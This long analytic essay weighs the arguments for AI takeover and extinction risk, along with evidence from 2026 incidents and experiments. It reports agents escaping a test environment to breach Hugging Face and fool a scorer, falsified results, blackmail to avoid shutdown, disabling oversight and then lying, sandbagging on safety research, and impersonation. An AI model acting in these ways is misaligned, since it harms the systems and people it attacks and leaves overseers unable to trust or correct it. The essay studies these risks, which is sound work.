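The weakest part of Thorstad's case is the step from understanding moral limits to respecting them, since a successful con artist understands honesty very well. Carlsmith had already argued that advanced AI would probably understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it pursue those things for their own sake. GPT-4o's answer shows how it responds in a conversation where it has no power and nothing to gain. Thorstad himself notes that an AI trying to disempower people would hardly announce it. The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 were much more capable than GPT-4o, so a lack of understanding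 is unlikely to explain the breakouts.

Thorstad may also ask for more than the argument needs. His catastrophic claim is about what a wide range of agents would probably do, while Carlsmith requires only that some released systems seek power. Suppose companies release 200 separately developed systems, each with a 1% chance of seeking power to a catastrophic degree. If those chances are independent, there is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one will. The chance of a successful takeover would be much lower, because that system would still have to overcome people and perhaps the other 199, but the danger would not depend on most AI systems wanting to take over.

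Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the claim of catastrophe, and that governments and donors who act on that claim should expect better arguments. He does not claim to have shown that AI is safe.

### Grown, not designed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't design an AI's goals, which is a reason to expect dangerous ones even in an AI that understands people perfectly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the training process they have in mind. A model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Each time it produces an answer, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. After billions of repetitions the model gives intelligent answers, but nobody has written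 its goals into the weights or can reliably read them there.

Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave. They also expect that an AI trained to succeed at difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently and act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.

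Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that these goals will be wrong comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them because sweet foods were rich in energy. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for leaving descendants could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that has learned to please people to want something just as loosely related to human welfare.

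They illustrate the point with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep its users chatting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts several versions of what Mink does after becoming superintelligent. In the simplest, it cages people and forces them to chat with constant delight. In another, it kills everyone and talks to artificial partners, which it prefers. In a third, it finds that certain meaningless strings of text suit its goal better than any conversation, and it spends eternity receiving them. While Mink is still weak, it tells its makers that it wants good chats with people, because that answer keeps the makers happy.

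Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training will almost certainly miss the goals under which people would flourish, because those goals are a tiny fraction of the ones that could emerge. This argument resembles the theorem's counting of rearranged rewards, and Thorstad's objection to the theorem applies here too. The fraction of possible goals that are good indicates the chance of getting a good one only if training picks goals almost at random.

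#### How good is the comparison with evolution?

Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, examine the results, invent tests and change the process. AI developers do all of these things, and their companies also need to sell useful products and obey the law.

The comparison is more troubling as a reply to Thorstad. People now understand that evolution selected them for leaving descendants, but knowing this has not made it their aim. They use contraception and drink diet cola. An AI like this could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still not share their aim. But evolution produced human desires long before anyone could understand its "purpose", whereas a language model learns about human values from the beginning of its training. We don't know whether that is enough to make the model share those values.

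Grace and Young note that people improved many biological products without knowing how they worked, and farmers were breeding better cattle thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes. Not understanding how an AI works makes surprises more likely, but it doesn't show that they would be large enough to threaten humanity. Unlike a badly bred cow, though, an AI might be able to hide its faults until people were relying on it.

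#### Would there be only one chance?

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could not find and fix such problems in time. Methods that work on an AI too weak to take over might fail on the first one that could, and nobody would survive to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe after testing it only on Earth.

Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why there should be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. If AI's abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to work out how to make AI safe would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

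Kraus also complains that the book sometimes assumes the world will build superintelligence without noticing the danger. In its takeover story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI when things go wrong. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then Jacob Coxon's warning had started politicians arguing about guardrails, so Kraus was right that people would notice. But Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that the problem remains unsolved despite this attention.

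Alexander accepts much of the book's reasoning but puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, while he guesses that its authors' institute would put it at 95–99%. That near-certainty is the weakest part of the book's case. The book gives good reasons to expect an AI's goals to differ from the intended ones, but many differences would be harmless, such as an excessive liking for green tea. Its conclusion also requires that the difference be lethal and that developers fail to detect or correct it in time.

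The size of the difference may also depend on how much power the AI has. A taste for sweetness was a fairly good guide to food while people could get sugar only from things like fruit and honey, but became a poor one once they learned to manufacture sweeteners. Similarly, an AI's goals might look almost right in every test its makers can safely run, and diverge from theirs only when the AI could reshape the world to suit its own goals. Gradual progress would help, because developers could see how each increase in power changed the AI's behaviour before allowing the next.

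## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

Bostrom and Carlsmith argued about power-seeking mostly from first principles because the AI systems of their time could do little that would test their ideas. Today's AI agents can plan, write software and break into computers, so researchers can observe how the agents act when a task gives them an incentive to misbehave.

If a current model deceives people, then ordinary training can produce a deceptive model, though developers may find the fault and fix it in stronger ones. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. A model may behave well because it has good goals, because it is too weak to do harm, or because it has detected that somebody is watching. Of these, only good goals would still protect people if the model were far more capable and nobody could supervise it.

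Reassurance based on a model's weakness can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) made three main claims about its model Claude Opus 4, namely that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, was poor at deception in such tasks, and lacked consistent dangerous goals. Every gain in ability weakens the first two claims. The third could also hold for a stronger model, but it is the hardest to check.

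### The judgement of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require an AI that could undermine human control, had a tendency to do so, and was used where it had the opportunity.

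Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, but not at high enough levels to enable it. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On longer tasks they lost track of their progress, and they often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to run copies of themselves. When models misbehaved in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

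An AI would also have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond the systems of the time. They expected this to change eventually. The length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months, but there was too little evidence to say whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would lead to a real loss of control.

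### The July 2026 incident

Five months later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, without being told to, they got out of their test environment and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

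Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents that had found one another on an improvised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until a week later (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

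OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, or earning a reward in an unintended way, as Niekum's robot did with its ladder. During one training run, models increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Some earned rewards this way, so the training strengthened the habit.

The agents also rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues note the test designers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

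The agents also readily adopted one another's goals. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", because it showed that capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

#### What were the agents trying to do?

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading the text that the agents had produced while reasoning. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Early accounts, including Platformer's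 *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained their answers, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Many agents gave more than one reason.

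| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

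The agents seldom wrote about deceiving people. In at least 7% of the records, agents had falsified results, but the examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. In one of the clearest attempts to mislead people, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description.

These findings have limitations. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, and they did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

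#### Was it only a failure of containment?

In an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A sceptic could say that the company had guarded dangerous software badly and then advertised how powerful it was.

OpenAI's own findings support part of this. Its systems for monitoring models' reasoning were not running during the test, but would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI had also missed chances to intervene. Staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and when a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June,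 the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios reported.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Whoever failed to contain them is at fault, but the escape is still evidence about how the agents behave. OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that the models had already used a message board to share ways of cheating during training, so the cybersecurity test doesn't explain away their behaviour.

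A hundredfold reduction might also be too small when a company runs a huge number of agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have taken part. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

Agents have also misbehaved with safeguards switched on. The safety company Trajectory Labs asked about 40 agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) that the agents targeted the real website of Epoch AI, the non-profit that runs the mathematics test. They sent 487 messages, posing as Epoch employees in some of them. When the researchers moved the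 experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

This test was contrived, because the instruction never to give up encouraged the same persistence that had caused trouble at OpenAI. But real users also give careless instructions and set impossible tasks.

Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing. The evaluation organisation METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many times agents ran without incident.

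### Does the February judgement still hold?

Some of the reasons behind it are out of date. The agents at OpenAI kept a complicated project going for several days, divided up the work and found new approaches when something blocked them. They did this on real systems, combining abilities that Bengio and colleagues had mostly seen one at a time in laboratories. They were still clumsy and sometimes undid one another's work.

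The conclusion about full loss of control has held up better. Most of the leading agents stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI later shut down the main model and restricted access to it. Regaining control took a lot of work, but it was neither impossible nor ruinously expensive.

The agents were mainly pursuing a test score, which did not require them to copy themselves elsewhere or keep running after the test. Stopping them might have been much harder if they had been trying to survive. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By August, OpenAI was warning that the abilities of today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

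### Experiments that tempt models

Researchers can rerun an experiment with one detail changed, which they can't do with a real incident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

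In the best-known experiment of this type, published in June 2025, Anthropic had 16 leading models each handle email for a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

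We can't infer from those rates how often an AI would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. The affair, deadline and compromising email also resemble a thriller plot, and a model trained on many thrillers may just have continued the story.

Even if the models were role-playing, a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends real threats. But if they were role-playing, their behaviour should change when the scene is reworded, whereas an AI with a lasting goal should pursue it under many different descriptions.

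#### More realistic temptations

In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind tried to make its tests more realistic by giving models coding tasks from its own safety research. The tasks gave each model an opportunity to sabotage safeguards, for example by tampering with a system that monitors models' reasoning, though the researchers had planted no weaknesses in the code. A model whose only goal was to complete its task would have no reason to sabotage the safeguards.

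The researchers also tested models in simulated workplaces. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage. At least some of the sabotage therefore depended on how the researchers described the scene, as one would expect if the models were role-playing.

Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that Gemini 4 Argon, the newest Gemini model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to. They also reported that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test result is evidence against the idea that every capable model will attack its safeguards whenever it can.

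How much we can learn from tests that find no sabotage depends on how many were run. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without sabotage would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that gave the model a million similar tasks could expect about 3,000 cases of sabotage.

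Gemini 4 Argon is also the model that targeted Epoch's website. The two results are compatible because the model left safety monitoring alone when it only had an opportunity to interfere, but broke rules when it was given an impossible task and told never to stop. That looks more like a reaction to pressure than a constant tendency to evade supervision.

SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries, reports OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6 Astra completed 40% fewer tasks when they were framed as safety research than as work on AI capabilities. The model invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions, without setting off the monitors that read its reasoning. Pressure to finish a task doesn't explain this behaviour so easily. It would be a serious problem for developers who hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe.

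The reason may still have nothing to do with power. An AI-written comment on the same page links the gap to unspoken ethical doubt, and puts the rate of silently withholding effort in real-world use at only 0.25%. Safety researchers often ask models to write deceptive or harmful material for tests, so a model that had learned to avoid such material might also avoid the research.

#### Models that notice the test

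Leading models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. In another part of the blackmail study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called the situation a test.

Some models behave worse when they notice they are being tested. Google DeepMind's researchers saw models conclude that the test was of their ability to deceive, and that they should therefore deceive to pass it. Awareness of a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use.

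Suppose a trustworthy model passes a certain kind of test 99% of the time, while an untrustworthy one that can't recognise tests passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes in a row favour trustworthiness by about 900 to 1. Now suppose the untrustworthy model recognises most tests and passes 95% of them. The same ten passes are then very weak evidence, favouring trustworthiness by only about 1.5 to 1.

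Reading a model's reasoning can help, because a model will sometimes write down that it is cheating or that it suspects a test. But training can make this evidence less reliable. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts that it mentioned in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

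### Cheating at a task and wanting power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected login details, took over computers and tried to alter the records of their own behaviour. These are the kinds of means we would expect from instrumental convergence. But their reasoning suggests they did these things to pass a test. Most of them would have had little reason to attack anyone if they had known the scorer would accept their answers.

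An AI that wanted lasting power might instead have submitted its answers, kept its access secret and saved it for later. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR assessed the leading companies' agents in May 2026 and found no apparent motive for the long-term pursuit of power, and no evidence that the agents were trying to fund themselves or set their own strategy. That assessment came before the July incident, but the later findings about the agents' motives are consistent with it.

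The distinction may matter little to the victim of an attack. Hugging Face's servers would have been just as compromised if the agents had wanted power for its own sake. Carlsmith's argument applies to systems that seek power in unintended ways, whether or not they value it for itself. Some agents at OpenAI had already stopped working on their own tasks and begun gathering access that might be useful to the group.

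The difference may also shrink as companies give AI longer tasks. An agent that cheats on a three-day test has a use for stolen access only until the test ends, but one that has to increase a company's profits over ten years could use it throughout.

Cheating at least gives developers a specific behaviour to train against. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. But training against misbehaviour can also teach a model to hide it, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

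Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Investigators could reconstruct the incident largely because the agents had written down their plans and mostly had not tried to hide them from people. A more capable system that tried to hide its plans might leave much less evidence.

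## Could an AI physically bring about human extinction?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did all their damage inside computers, and engineers stopped them by locking them out. An AI that set out to kill everyone would need the means to do it in the physical world, against more than eight billion people who live on every continent and would fight back.

### Killing everyone is harder than killing almost everyone

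In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change. They counted only disasters that would leave no survivors, and did not ask whether an AI would attempt one.

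The nine nuclear-armed countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. If they were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover a square roughly 110 kilometres on a side. Vermeer's team concluded that firing all of them would be cataclysmic but would probably leave some people alive, even after the fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

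The team worried more about engineered disease, which they judged a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in two million. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them all.

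Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team found that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. But this would take a few hundred million tonnes, so the AI would need to run a global chemical industry without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and keep running after society collapsed so that it could kill the survivors. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

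#### Does the AI have to want extinction?

Vermeer's first condition, that an AI must aim to cause extinction, is stricter than it needs to be. In Nate Soares's argument from indifference, people die because an AI takes the sunlight and materials they depend on. An AI that already controlled the world's industry could make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to. The RAND analysis is most informative about an earlier stage, when people still run the farms and power stations and an AI would have to attack people on purpose.

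Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of such dangers, replied to RAND that an AI in control would not need to act quickly. It could take centuries, or billions of years, and past genocides required very little technology. The 800,000 survivors of a plague could rebuild if the plague were a single event, but they would have much less chance of doing so if the AI that released it still controlled the world.

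That reply is convincing about what could follow a permanent loss of control, but it doesn't explain how people would lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a first failure to extinction needs its own evidence. Harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to fail to recover. Evidence that an AI could cause a terrible disaster supports only the early steps. The steps are not independent, though, because an AI that could defeat every attempt to stop it would probably also be good at preventing a recovery.

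### How quickly could AI become capable enough?

No AI in 2026 comes close to running a chemical industry in secret. The worry is that AI might improve so quickly that people have little time to react, which could happen if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. I. J. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom expressed the idea as a fraction:

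rate of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of improving further.

Better AI increases research capability, but the remaining discoveries also get harder because researchers usually make the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether capability or difficulty grows faster.

Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and each doubling also doubles the research effort. The table shows what happens if each doubling is 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times as hard as the one before. Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable.

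| Each doubling is harder by | Months taken by the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 33 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. In theory, ability becomes infinite after four years. In practice some limit would stop this first, but this is the pattern people call an explosion. In the bottom row, AI still improves itself, but the improvement gradually fades. The two rows differ by only one number, which nobody knows how to measure well.

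Some work, such as building a data centre or running a long experiment, also takes time however clever the researcher is. If such work takes up three of the 12 months in the first doubling, and just as long in every later one, ten doublings in the top row take 5.3 years instead of 3.8. More importantly, no doubling can then take less than three months, so growth becomes very fast but does not explode to infinity.

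### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticised the arguments about power-seeking, thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is just as weak. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, begins with how strong the claim is. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Such a claim needs unusually strong evidence, and a period of rapid growth isn't enough. World population also grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in November 2026, but it was a little over eight billion when that month passed.

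Thorstad's next objection is about the denominator of Bostrom's fraction. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by spending vastly more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

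A single bottleneck could also slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time becomes instant and the other tenth can't speed up, the program becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits create such bottlenecks. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that more computing power produces proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

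#### How strong are they?

The last objection depends on the scale used to measure progress. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means ten-to-one odds, whether the players are beginners or champions. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating therefore rises steadily while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is the true one, and nobody knows which better measures an AI's ability to do research or take over a power grid.

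The fishing argument is harder to answer. It shows that the bottom of the fraction grows, which defenders of the explosion generally accept, but not that it will grow faster than the top. The semiconductor industry had to hire people to increase its research effort, whereas an AI company can run another thousand copies of its best AI researcher as soon as it has the chips. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, citing how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad rightly answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when there were plenty of easy ideas, is weak evidence about the hundredth improvement.

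But a takeover may not require anything like infinite growth. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, but he allows that research might still go "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Three doublings, which would make AI eight times as capable as today's, take about two years and four months in the top row of the table and less than four years in the bottom row. If an AI that capable could escape human control, even a process that was already slowing might produce one.

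### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, AI could do half of all year-long tasks of this kind by autumn 2028.

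The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handled uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's pace that is only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was easier than it looked.

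The trend may not carry over to ordinary work, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the extrapolated and company horizons both grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would put the company horizons only about 18 months behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

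Judgement may be AI's weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that writes excellent code but can't tell which experiments are worth running would speed up research but couldn't direct it.

#### Anthropic's doubling

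The strongest evidence that the loop has begun comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. At Anthropic's request, the published assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

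Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in that assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers to produce this result. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive two or three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work, so the work has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten.

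Cotra compares this much help to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. If each speed-up led to another, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation also supports Thorstad, since ten times the work has produced only twice the progress. Under Cotra's square-root rule, doubling the pace of finding methods again would take at least four times as much work, unless the supply of computers for experiments also grew.

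Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding as well, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked for a bottleneck or how near one might be.

#### A different picture at Google

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

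Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might have to help more and more just to keep progress steady, and a company that lost that help would slow down. Google may also be behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or the situation may have changed in six weeks. In any case, an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement.

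The reports from the two companies fit the middle and top rows of the table about equally well. One company's rate of progress has roughly doubled and the other's has not visibly changed. Neither has enough years of data to show whether returns compound or diminish.

### From computers to the physical world

Of the abilities Vermeer's team thought an AI would need, breaking into computer systems has advanced fastest. In April 2026, an AI completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

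Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Even so, going from a beginner's network to an expert's in eight months is rapid progress.

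Controlling a company's network falls far short of controlling its factories. An intruder might halt a production line or steal the company's designs, but workers can cut the power, repair the machines and run some of them by hand. An AI would need the workers' cooperation, or something to replace them, to use a factory for its own purposes.

### An AI needs people to keep running

At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls such an attack "suicide" for the AI. Data centres run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Their chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few firms, spread across different countries, handle each stage, and much of what they know exists only in the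 heads of experienced engineers. Other companies have struggled to copy this expertise.

A superintelligence might work out how to do all of it, but it could not be sure until it had tried. If it acted without practising, an AI with long-term goals would be risking its whole future on untested skills. The post argues that practising would expose it, because people could spot an AI making its own chips far more easily than they could spot it lying about its goals.

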